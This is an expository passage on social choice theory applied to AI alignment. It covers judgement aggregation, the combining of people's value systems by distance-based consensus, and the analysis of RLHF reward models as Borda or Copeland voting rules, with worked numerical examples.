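If people often miss real differences, seeking the truth leads to the answer that the Pareto condition requires. Giving every judgement equal consideration doesn't always mean adopting the most common one.

Rabinowicz left most of these questions open in 2011 and hoped to answer them in joint work with the philosopher Stephan Hartmann. The abstract of the 2016 chapter still presents the performance of distance-based rules as a question. Rabinowicz (2021) lists publications up to July of that year, and none is a joint paper with Hartmann. Hartmann and Jan Sprenger did study a closely related problem involving judgements that depend on each other.

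### The discursive dilemma

In the contract case from an earlier section, one majority of judges accepts the first ground for liability and another accepts the second, but most judges reject liability. Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma. Like a Condorcet cycle, it arises because the people who belong to both majorities are not themselves a majority. A value ranking can be seen as a set of connected judgements, such as "A is at least as good as B", so a Condorcet cycle in value rankings is a problem of the same kind.

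Rabinowicz gives a more extreme version with three grounds. Suppose a project should go ahead only if it is legal, safe and affordable. Each of three committee members rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Every claim has a two-to-one majority, but all three members oppose the project.

In the premise-based procedure, members vote on each ground and the results determine the conclusion, so the project is approved. In the conclusion-based procedure, members vote only on the conclusion, so the project is rejected. Choosing the consistent set of answers closest to the members' own also leads to rejection. Approval differs from each member's answers on two of the four questions, which makes six differences in total, while adopting any one member's answers makes only four.

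In the contract case, the distances give a three-way tie between the judges' positions. Nehring and Pivato point out that giving equal weight to grounds and conclusions is arbitrary, since the two have different roles. If disagreement about liability counts for less than disagreement about one of the grounds, the closest position finds the defendant liable, but if it counts for more, the closest positions find the defendant not liable. Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins object that simple distances count some disagreements twice, which is one argument for giving liability a low weight. Two judges who agree that the contract was valid but disagree about whether the defendant broke it must also disagree about liability. Leaving liability out of the distance gives the same result as the premise-based procedure.

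*Scoring rules for judgment aggregation* (Dietrich, 2011) shows that all these methods can be written in the same form. Each method gives every judgement points based on the members' answers, then selects the consistent set of judgements with the highest total. Choosing between the methods therefore means deciding what should earn points.

Which procedure is more reliable depends on what the group needs to get right. Suppose each of the three judges is right about each ground with probability 70 percent, independently of everything else:

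| Truth | Premise-based verdict correct | Conclusion-based verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both grounds hold | 61% | 49% |
| One ground holds | 83% | 89% |
| Neither ground holds | 95% | 98% |

The conclusion-based procedure does better whenever the defendant isn't liable, because a judge who wrongly rejects a ground may still reach the right verdict. But a judge recognises that a defendant is liable only by being right about both grounds, which happens 49 percent of the time. Because that is less than half, adding judges eventually makes the conclusion-based procedure almost certain to clear a liable defendant. The premise-based procedure becomes almost certain to be right in all three situations.

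*Judgment Aggregation and the Problem of Tracking the Truth* (Hartmann and Sprenger, 2009) compares several procedures by how often they get both the decision and the reasons right. In the published version, Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) prove that the premise-based procedure is better for this more demanding goal. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* reports that Bovens and Rabinowicz had earlier compared it with one other procedure and found it superior most of the time. These results matter for committees that have to justify their decisions, whereas a group that only wants to satisfy its members' preferences doesn't need to agree on reasons.

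### Can a group be right about values?

Some philosophers deny that value judgements can be true. A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that they express feelings and state no facts. On that view, there is no true ranking for voters to find, as jury theorems assume, and no distance from the truth to measure. Rabinowicz accepts that the search for truth requires that value judgements are correct or incorrect and that people can judge them well.

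A distance-based rule can still be useful without such truths. Nehring and Pivato treat distance as the burden that a compromise places on each person. But Ayer's view also weakens the first half of Rabinowicz's argument. If judging two options equal only means feeling the same approval for both, the seven people in the ten-person case are much like indifferent voters, and it is harder to explain why ranking A above B would wrong them.

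In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) explores a view between these positions, on which moral facts depend on what a community of advisers would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. If all these advisers strictly prefer A to B, then A is morally better, because nothing beyond their preferences could make them wrong. Adler doesn't extend this argument to the Pareto condition, because if three advisers think A is better and seven think the two are equal, the advisers disagree with each other. But he adds that other principles may lead to the condition anyway. One rule he discusses counts A as at least as good as B only when every adviser does. In the ten-person case, all ten advisers think A is at least as good as B, but three deny that B is at least as good as A, so this rule makes A better.

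Adler gives all advisers equal weight because their preferences determine the moral facts. He notes that if their judgements were only evidence of independent facts, some advisers might be experts and deserve more weight. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) raises the corresponding question for the Kemeny rule, which finds the most likely true ranking when all voters are equally reliable. Multiplying the probabilities of everyone's judgements gives a voter who judges each pair correctly with probability $p$ a weight of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A voter who is right 90 percent of the time outweighs five voters who are each right 60 percent of the time.

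## How are people's value systems combined for use in AI?

Some researchers want AI systems to act on the combined values of a society instead of values that developers choose. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers would still have to make ethical choices about whose values count, how to measure those values and how to combine them.

One of Baum's examples is a self-driving car that can save either time or energy. If it learns only from its passengers, it may drive fast, because they enjoy the shorter trip while everyone shares the pollution. Counting future generations would favour saving energy, but somebody has to guess what those people would want. If AI systems count too, someone can outvote humanity by making enough copies of one system.

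The way people's values are measured can also change the result. An environmentalist may drive fast and disapprove of it, so her driving data would suggest the opposite of what she would say if asked. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains. The rates ranged from −6 percent a year, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in method.

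Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, so a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Giving each person equal influence might have prevented this.

Developers can't leave these decisions to the AI system, because it needs some answer before it can consult anyone. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States depended on a vote among men. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), adds that people could manipulate a society's values to bias the AI systems that learn from those values.

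### What a value system contains

Researchers who combine values need a precise description of what each person believes. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, define a value system as four things:

- a set of values, such as respect or safety
- a set of actions or policies to choose from
- judgements of how far each action promotes or harms each value
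- priorities among the values

Two people can share a value but judge actions differently by it. Wearing black to a funeral shows respect in Western cultures, while some Asian cultures favour white. In one definition of a value system, a judgement is a number from −1, for an action that strongly harms the value, to 1, for an action that strongly promotes it. A priority is a number from 0 to 1 for each pair of values. For environmental protection over economic development, a priority of 0.75 means clearly favouring the environment, and 0.5 means indifference. Everyone uses the same lists of values and actions, so only the judgements and priorities need combining.

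### From the majority to the outlier

The method, which Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, looks for the consensus closest to everyone's value system. For a single number, such as one priority, it chooses the $c$ that minimises

$$\left(\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - c|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s number, $w_i$ is that person's weight and $p$ is at least 1. For a whole table of numbers, the sum includes every entry. The method combines judgements and priorities separately.

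Suppose five people grade their preference for freedom over safety as 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and all have equal weight:

| p | Consensus | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.35 |

The consensus is the median when $p$ is 1 and the mean when $p$ is 2. Larger values of $p$ give more weight to the largest distances. As $p$ approaches infinity, only the largest distance counts, so the consensus is halfway between the lowest and highest grades. In this example, that consensus puts freedom first, although four of the five people put safety first.

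Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p = 1$ utilitarian and $p = \infty$ egalitarian, because $p = \infty$ gives the best possible result for the worst-off person. But "worst-off" here means only that the person's views are furthest from the consensus, and that person may be rich and powerful. The egalitarian consensus also doesn't depend on how many people hold each view, so a thousand more people at 0.2 wouldn't move it. And someone with an extreme view can pull it toward that view by exaggerating. If the person at 0.9 reports 1 instead, the consensus rises from 0.55 to 0.60.

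### What the European data show

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey, treating each country as one individual. The two values were religiosity and permissiveness. A country's priority for religiosity was the share of its people who called religion important in their lives. This share ranged from 22 percent in Czechia to 94 percent in Georgia. They took the judgements for the two values from religious and non-religious people's answers to two other questions, one about divorce and one about same-sex couples as parents.

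The consensus priority for religiosity over permissiveness depended on both $p$ and the weights:

| p | Equal weight for each country | Weight by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, permissiveness comes first when $p$ is 1 or 2, and religiosity comes first when $p$ is 3 or more. Large countries such as Germany, France and Britain favour permissiveness, but their size matters less as $p$ grows. When $p$ is infinite, only Georgia and Czechia matter, and 0.58 is the midpoint between them. The weights also affect the judgements. When $p$ is 1, the consensus among religious people on same-sex parents is −0.288 if countries count equally and 0.007 if people count equally.

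The result for $p = 1$ with equal weights does not determine whether religiosity or permissiveness ranks first. Seventeen countries favour permissiveness and 17 favour religiosity. The two in the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, and every number between them has the same total distance from the 34 countries. The reported 0.504 puts religiosity first, but 0.49 is an equally good answer and would put permissiveness first.

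The egalitarian judgements aren't unique either. The 2022 paper gives non-religious people's consensus on divorce as 0.234, and the 2024 paper gives 0.159. Both are optimal because at infinity the method minimises only the largest disagreement in the table, which is between Azerbaijan and Iceland over same-sex parents. The other entries can change a good deal without increasing that disagreement.

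Lera-Leri and colleagues present the European case as a simplified illustration. The share of people who find religion important is a rough proxy for which of two values people prioritize, because a religious person may also value permissiveness.

The second case concerns 795 residents of a Dutch municipality who divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. Other researchers had used these answers to estimate whether each person considered each of five values relevant (1) or irrelevant (0) to each policy. Both extremes of $p$ produced almost useless results. At $p = 1$, the consensus was that no value was relevant to any policy, because no value had majority support for any of them. At $p = \infty$, every entry was one half, because at least one person had a 1 and at least one had a 0 for every value and policy. Only the mean preserved the differences. For instance,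 it showed that leadership mattered to 45 percent of people for the policy that put the municipality in charge, and self-determination to 40 percent for the policy of letting residents generate their own energy.

### Who chooses p?

Somebody has to choose $p$, which is a new form of Baum's question about combining values. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how far the consensus for each $p$ lies from the two extremes, though the plot doesn't justify choosing any particular $p$. The consensus was equally far from both extremes at a $p$ of about 3 in the Dutch case and between 2 and 3 in the European one.

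Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, suggest matching $p$ to the situation. For participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, they recommend a $p$ between the extremes to give poorer residents more influence, because low turnout tends to benefit wealthier people. In Paris in 2023, 137,622 people took part, about 6.5 percent of residents. But a higher $p$ helps people with unusual views, whatever their income. If poorer residents are underrepresented in the data, giving more weight to the poorer residents who did take part corrects this more directly.

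Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, let the people concerned choose how their values are combined. Each person grades utilitarian against egalitarian principles. The method combines these grades into one value of $p$, such as 2.3, and uses it to combine everyone's values. In tests with data from the European Social Survey, this represented people better than the alternatives when their principles matched their personal values. The designer must still choose a rule for combining the grades. Trevorrow and Ajmeri combine them under many values of $p$ and average the results.

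### A consensus that nobody would act on

Whatever the value of $p$, merging opposed judgements can give a value a meaning that nobody holds. Abia Alonso and colleagues use the example of security, which some people associate with gun control and others with owning a gun. Suppose half the population judges that gun control promotes security (a score of 1) and the other half judges that it harms security (a score of −1). The mean is 0, so the consensus is that gun control neither promotes nor harms security, which both sides reject. The midpoint is also 0, and at $p = 1$ every number from −1 to 1 fits the judgements equally well.

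When people define "security" differently, one suggested remedy is to replace it with two values, personal security and public security. People can then agree on what each one means and disagree only about which matters more. Other remedies are to have people discuss the definition first, or to group people who already share a definition.

Abia Alonso and colleagues also point out that a consensus value system needn't lead to consensus decisions. A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Three people are considering a new road. Each thinks that it harms the value they care about most and promotes the other two. The table gives each judgement, with the person's priority for that value in brackets, and the last column adds up the judgements multiplied by the priorities:

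| | Nature | Safety | Fairness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1 (0.8) | 1 (0.1) | 1 (0.1) | −0.6 |
| Person 2 | 1 (0.1) | −1 (0.8) | 1 (0.1) | −0.6 |
| Person 3 | 1 (0.1) | 1 (0.1) | −1 (0.8) | −0.6 |
| Mean | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.33 |

All three people oppose the road, but an AI system that followed their average value system would build it. It would also build the road if it followed the medians, and at $p = \infty$ it would be indifferent.

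In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, such as combining several values into one verdict, from social aggregation, which combines the views of several people. The road example is a version of the discursive dilemma, with values in place of grounds. The group rejects the road if moral aggregation comes first and approves it if social aggregation comes first.

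Abia Alonso and colleagues propose measuring the distance between two value systems by how much the resulting decisions would differ, a principle they call Minimal Decision Divergence. Any value system that rejects the road would then be at distance zero from all three people. This is a good remedy when the decisions are known in advance, as in a budget vote. It is weaker for an AI system that will face new decisions, because people who oppose the road for different reasons may disagree about the next project. As of 2025, the proposal had no working method and had not been tested.

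### Several agreements instead of one

If no single value system represents a population well, a method can look for several. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a limit on how far an agreement may be from their own value system. The method links two people if the distance between their value systems is within both their limits. In each round, everyone moves a little towards the people they are linked to, while a second force pulls them back towards their original position. Links form and break as positions change. The population eventually splits into groups, each with its own agreement.

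Within a group, the agreement is a weighted mean, in which people who give a value a high priority have more influence over what that value means. In one of the paper's examples, four friends rate the safety of a private car as 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their priorities for safety are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The plain mean is 3.5. If all four ended up in one group, the method would give about 3.1, because the second friend, who cares most about safety, would have four times as much influence as the first.

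Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to the Dutch energy data, this time with 876 participants, and to 36 countries in the European Values Study. They had no information about how far people were willing to move, so they set the same limit for everyone, based on the distances between value systems in the data:

| Limit | Groups in the Dutch case | Groups in the European case |
|---|---|---|
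| A quarter of all distances are smaller | 45 | 11 |
| Half are smaller | 8 | 2 |
| Three quarters are smaller | 3 | 1 |
| The largest distance | 1 | – |

Dividing one Dutch group into eight reduced the average distance between members' views of which values were relevant from 2.47 to 0.84. The eight groups wanted different policies. For example, one group's top choice was to become a major energy supplier for the Netherlands, which another group ranked last. Dividing people into 45 groups produced one large group and many small ones, often with a single member.

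One of the two European groups was mainly eastern, but also included Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. The other was mainly western and leaned towards permissiveness. According to the paper, the more religious group judged divorce and same-sex parents more favourably. The figures for individual countries show the opposite, so the labels on the two sets of results are probably swapped.

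Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people were substantially better off with a separate consensus for each group than with a single consensus using $p = 1$ or $p = \infty$. They score how well off people are by the squared distance between the consensus and each person's own value system, with smaller distances scoring higher, and their method maximises this score within each group. Splitting a group can therefore never lower the total, and putting each person in their own group would give a perfect score. They also left out $p = 2$, the alternative most similar to their own measure. The results confirm that the populations contain distinct groups, but they don't show that a separate consensus for each group leads to better decisions.

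Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that the limits put Minimal Decision Divergence into practice. But the limits apply to distances between values, and a small change in priorities can reverse a decision when two options are almost equally good.

Several agreements are useful if different people can live under different decisions. The municipality could adopt different energy policies in different districts, as the paper suggests. But it must either build a large wind park or not, so the groups would still need a rule for combining their agreements on that choice.

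*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) also objects to the amount of data earlier methods need, since each person must put a number on every possible decision under every value. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues instead use comparisons in which people say which of two courses of action serves each value better and which they prefer overall. The method learns one shared meaning for each value and a separate set of priorities for each group. It favours groups that represent their members accurately and differ clearly from each other. Assuming a shared meaning is reasonable in fields such as medicine, where people largely agree on what the values mean, but it leaves the method unable to represent disputes over meaning, like the one over guns and security.

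### Priorities that contradict each other

Combining priorities one pair at a time can also produce a Condorcet cycle. Suppose three people rank freedom, safety and fairness in the three orders that form a cycle. The formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues then puts freedom over safety, safety over fairness and fairness over freedom, each with a grade of 1 when $p$ is 1 and 0.67 when $p$ is 2. This problem doesn't arise in their European case, because it has only two values, or in their Dutch case, because it combines positions in a ranking.

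Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, study a similar problem in which people express priorities as ratios. Three voters say how the harm from clearing a unit of forest, using a gallon of gasoline and creating a bag of trash compare:

| | Gallons per unit of forest | Bags per gallon | Bags per unit of forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
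| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter's ratios are consistent, but the medians aren't, because 200 gallons at 2 bags each make 400 bags, not 300. The rule selects the consistent ratios with the smallest total difference from the votes, which are 200, 1.5 and 300. It changes the smallest number because changing the larger ones would add more to the total.

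The result therefore depends on the units. If we measure forest in units 10,000 times smaller, the forest ratios become tiny and the rule changes those instead. A gallon of gasoline then becomes as bad as 2 bags of trash rather than 1.5, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

Conitzer and colleagues solve this by measuring differences between logarithms. Changing the units adds the same amount to the logarithm of every vote and of the result, so the differences stay the same. They proved that this is the only distance-based rule that meets a strict standard of independence from units and always picks the median when there are only two activities. Logarithms also turn the requirement that ratios multiply correctly into addition, so a computer can find a solution quickly.

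In this example, however, several sets of ratios tie as optimal under the logarithmic rule, including 200, 1.5 and 300; 150, 2 and 300; and 200, 2 and 400. Minimising squared differences between logarithms would break the tie by giving the geometric means, about 182, 1.82 and 330, which are always consistent if each voter's ratios are. But geometric means, like ordinary ones, lack the median's protection against exaggeration.

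Convergence voting is another way to turn contradictory pairwise priorities into consistent scores. Lera-Leri, Hernández-Sánchez, Conitzer and their colleagues don't test it on values, and in 2025 Abia Alonso and colleagues knew of only one published method for combining value systems, the distance-based one. If each European country split its vote between the two values according to its priorities, convergence voting would give religiosity 53.5 percent with equal weights and 49.5 percent with population weights, the same scores as when $p$ is 2. With more values, dividing security into personal and public security might clear up a dispute about meaning, but if most people gave the two similar priority, the division could also change which of the other values comes first.

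## Which voting rule is hidden in training AI on human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. The formula that turns these comparisons into scores also combines conflicting opinions, whereas the methods in the previous section have a separate step in which someone chooses how to combine them. Under simple conditions, the resulting rule is the Borda count.

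People called annotators first compare two answers to a prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that this single score has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, and also reflects the annotators' culture and how the comparison was framed.

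### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Suppose the reward model can give each answer any score, and annotators compare every pair equally often. Let $p_{xy}$ be the share of annotators who prefer $x$ to $y$. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this share as $\sigma(s_x - s_y)$, where $s$ stands for the scores and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The usual fit chooses the scores that minimise

$$-\sum_{x \neq y} p_{xy} \ln \sigma(s_x - s_y).$$

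At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For $s_x$, this gives

$$\sum_{y \neq x} p_{xy} = \sum_{y \neq x} \sigma(s_x - s_y).$$

The left side is the Borda score of $x$ divided by the number of annotators. The right side is the total that the fitted model predicts. Adding one half to both sides, for a comparison of $x$ with itself, makes the right side the same increasing function of the fitted score for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

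Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for RLHF with annotators who disagree. Their version adds a small penalty for large scores, which keeps the scores finite without changing their order.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red has a Borda score of 7, blue has 6 and green has 2, so red comes first although three of the five people like blue best. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives red a score of 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0, and these scores predict the following results:

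| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are wrong by about 18 points, and the first has the wrong winner. But each colour's average win rate is right, and is the same in both columns: 70 percent for red, 60 percent for blue and 20 percent for green. Convergence voting also puts red first, with 46 percent to blue's 43.

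Training the language model can turn a small lead into a large one. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ measures how strongly the training favours high scores. If a model starts out equally likely to name each colour, it names red 51 percent of the time and blue 38 percent when $\beta$ is 1, but red 95 percent of the time when $\beta$ is 10.

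The size of a lead therefore matters more than in an election. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, adapt the Condorcet condition by requiring the winner's score to exceed its rivals' by a set margin. They also argue that some conditions for election rules, such as never producing a tie, have no clear counterpart for a reward model.

### Majority labels give the Copeland rule

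Many developers ask several annotators about the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule, though it looks like removing noise from the data. Every share $p_{xy}$ becomes 1 or 0, so the left side of the equation counts the majority contests an answer wins, and the same fit now ranks answers by the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so the winner changes to blue.

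When the majorities form a consistent ranking, as they do here, the fit also needs the penalty for large scores, because the best-fitting scores would otherwise be infinite.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asks why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates almost all the basic conditions of social choice theory. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), part of the answer is that RLHF does follow majorities and elect Condorcet winners if a single person labels each comparison. The shares are then 1 or 0, as with majority labels.

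But one person's choice can differ from the majority's. If a different random member of the five-person group labels each pair of colours, red wins both its contests 40 percent of the time and blue wins both its contests 36 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent, the labels form a cycle and all three colours tie. With real data, a reward model also learns from many similar answers at once. Together, the single labels on those answers may approximate the original shares, which would restore the Borda order.

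### Compromise and its costs

Red wins under Borda because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptance over deep support. An answer that everyone finds reasonable can beat one that most people love and the rest dislike, and critics say this rewards blandness.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care, so the rule can harm a minority with a strong need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grants less.

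The same paper shows why strong needs count for so little. If we replace each person's score for an answer with its percentile among all their scores, the average percentile is the answer's Borda score. An answer that goes from fairly good to life-changing for someone may barely rise in percentile. This doesn't matter when people's tastes vary in the same way for every answer, because Borda score and average benefit then rank the answers in the same order. Giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

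No other way of fitting the same comparisons can fully solve this problem. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) constructs pairs of populations that produce identical data. In one pair, everyone in the first population scores answer B 0.69 points above A. In the second, half the people score B 6.91 points above A and the other half score it 0.69 points below. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, B wins two thirds of the comparisons in both populations, although its average advantage is 0.69 points in the first and 3.11 in the second.

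Annotators also have a reason to bury a strong rival, as voters do in any Borda election.

### Conflicting instructions

A single reward model also has to combine conflicting goals when annotators follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half they had chosen the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers:

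| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13% | 66% |

The model trained on both halves sometimes gave a harmful answer a high score because the answer was very helpful. For the last row, the researchers trained a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer and used a value near the bottom of that range. This lowers the score of any answer on which the two goals conflict. The method roughly halved the failures, even though the researchers didn't tell the model which instruction each annotator had followed. The test covered only the reward models, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot trained with them would produce harmful answers.

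### The sampled answers affect the result

The Borda score of an answer depends on what it competes against, and in RLHF the competitors are whatever answers developers happened to sample. Suppose a share $g$ of the sampled answers in the colour example say green, and the others say red or blue. Red does 40 percentage points better than blue against green. Against red or blue it does 10 points worse, if a colour's contest with itself counts as half a win. Red's overall lead over blue is therefore

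$$0.4g - 0.1(1-g) = 0.5g - 0.1.$$

Red comes first only if more than a fifth of the sampled answers are green, although green is nobody's first choice. If the sample contained three wordings of red, three of blue and one of green, blue would come first.

Such duplicates are common in AI training, and Procaccia and colleagues show that even a single exact copy can change which answer comes first. In their example, A beats B in 64 percent of comparisons, B beats C in 64 percent and C beats A in 55 percent. These are the sums of each answer's average win rates, including one half for a comparison with itself:

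| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying C | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| After copying C | 2.04 | 2.14 | 1.91 |

The copy adds 0.64 to B's total but 0.45 to A's, so B overtakes A even though nobody's opinion of either has changed, as with duplicates in convergence voting.

Developers can merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to identify. Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space where similar texts are close together. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other sampled answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the weights of both its answers. In the example, C and its copy would share C's original weight, so A would stay first.

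In another of their examples, the space is a square with answers at three corners, and one answer has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside it raises the pair's combined weight to 0.42, while the other answers' weights fall from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. The researchers proved that if people's opinions change gradually across the space, a close enough copy changes the fitted scores only slightly.

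Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". The AI model GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward before the researchers added near-copies of answers, and art had the highest afterwards. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. The test used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice. Their proof also assumes that every pair of answers is compared many times, while in real datasets each answer may appear in only one comparison.

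The weights also depend on how the developer represents the texts and measures the distance between them. Halpern and colleagues write that the developer must now decide when two answers count as close, instead of finding duplicates. A large weight means only that an answer has few neighbours, so a strange answer that nobody would seriously give could have more influence than a sensible one with many similar rivals.

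### Ranking an answer below one that everybody likes less

So far we have assumed that the reward model can give each answer any score, in which case a Borda ranking always respects unanimous preferences. But a real reward model has to score answers that weren't in its training data, so it calculates scores from features of the text, and changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

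They study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. This is like taking a trained language model and adjusting only its last layer. They also assume that each annotator's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features, so the model is able to express any annotator's preferences. The following version of their example has 60 annotators who give the two features weights of 1 and 3, and 40 who give them weights of −1 and 0:

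| Answer | Features | Score from the 60 | Score from the 40 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.3 |
| C2 | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.003 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 100 annotators prefer C2 to C, but the fitted model ranks C higher. A group of 60 and a group of 40 rank A, B and C in opposite orders, and the best compromise for these three answers has a weight of about 0.27 on the first feature and almost none on the second. The 60 prefer C2 to C because of its second feature, which has almost no effect on the model's ranking. The 40 prefer C2 because it has less of the first feature, but the model gives that feature a positive weight because the majority likes more of it.

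The unanimous comparison can't correct the weights because C2 and C are so similar that ranking them correctly hardly improves the overall fit. The original proof also includes near-copies of A and B, which keep the comparisons balanced. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that one set of weights in the proof is incorrect but can be corrected. The table uses corrected weights of 1 and 3.

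Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to limits on the size of the weights. They show that it can occur even with a single annotator if such a limit is imposed. Suppose the features are (1, 0) for answer X, (−0.1, 0.1) for Y and (0, 0) for Z, and the squares of the two weights must add up to 1. An annotator with weights of 0.45 and 0.89 ranks the answers X, Y, Z. The best fit has weights of about 1.00 and 0.06, which rank Y below Z. Its total error is 1.34, compared with 1.68 for the annotator's own weights, because increasing X's lead over both rivals reduces the error more than ranking Y and Z correctly. When annotators disagree, no explicit limit is necessary, because large weights would make the model very confident about comparisons on which people are divided, and this would increase the error.

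Hundreds of annotators rarely all prefer the same answer. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the problem matters more when developers have an AI system judge answers by a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. If each principle counts as a voter, an answer can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### Repairs for the unanimity failure

Majority labels don't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues proved that if the reward must be a weighted sum of features, every rule that uses only the direction of each majority sometimes overrules a unanimous preference. Such a rule treats a majority of 51 percent the same as one of 100 percent, so when no set of weights satisfies every majority, it may violate a unanimous one.

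Ge and colleagues adapt the Copeland rule. Their version fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the answer with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The resulting ranking agrees with every majority whenever a weighted sum can produce such a ranking. To use the rule, developers would have to estimate from samples which preferences are unanimous and which answer in each pair the majority prefers. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical result and don't claim that it outperforms existing methods.

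Unanimity can also fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limited weights. They also proved that unanimity holds for weighted sums if the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point equally often in every direction, under some further assumptions. No large comparison can then dominate the fit, but majorities can still lose. Real datasets don't look like this, though developers could get closer by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

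Adding features can also expose new conflicts. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as identical, and the other arises because no set of scores can reproduce the combined preferences. Suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one. A model with few features might treat two of them as the same. A model with more features can distinguish all three, but no set of scores can match the resulting cycle.

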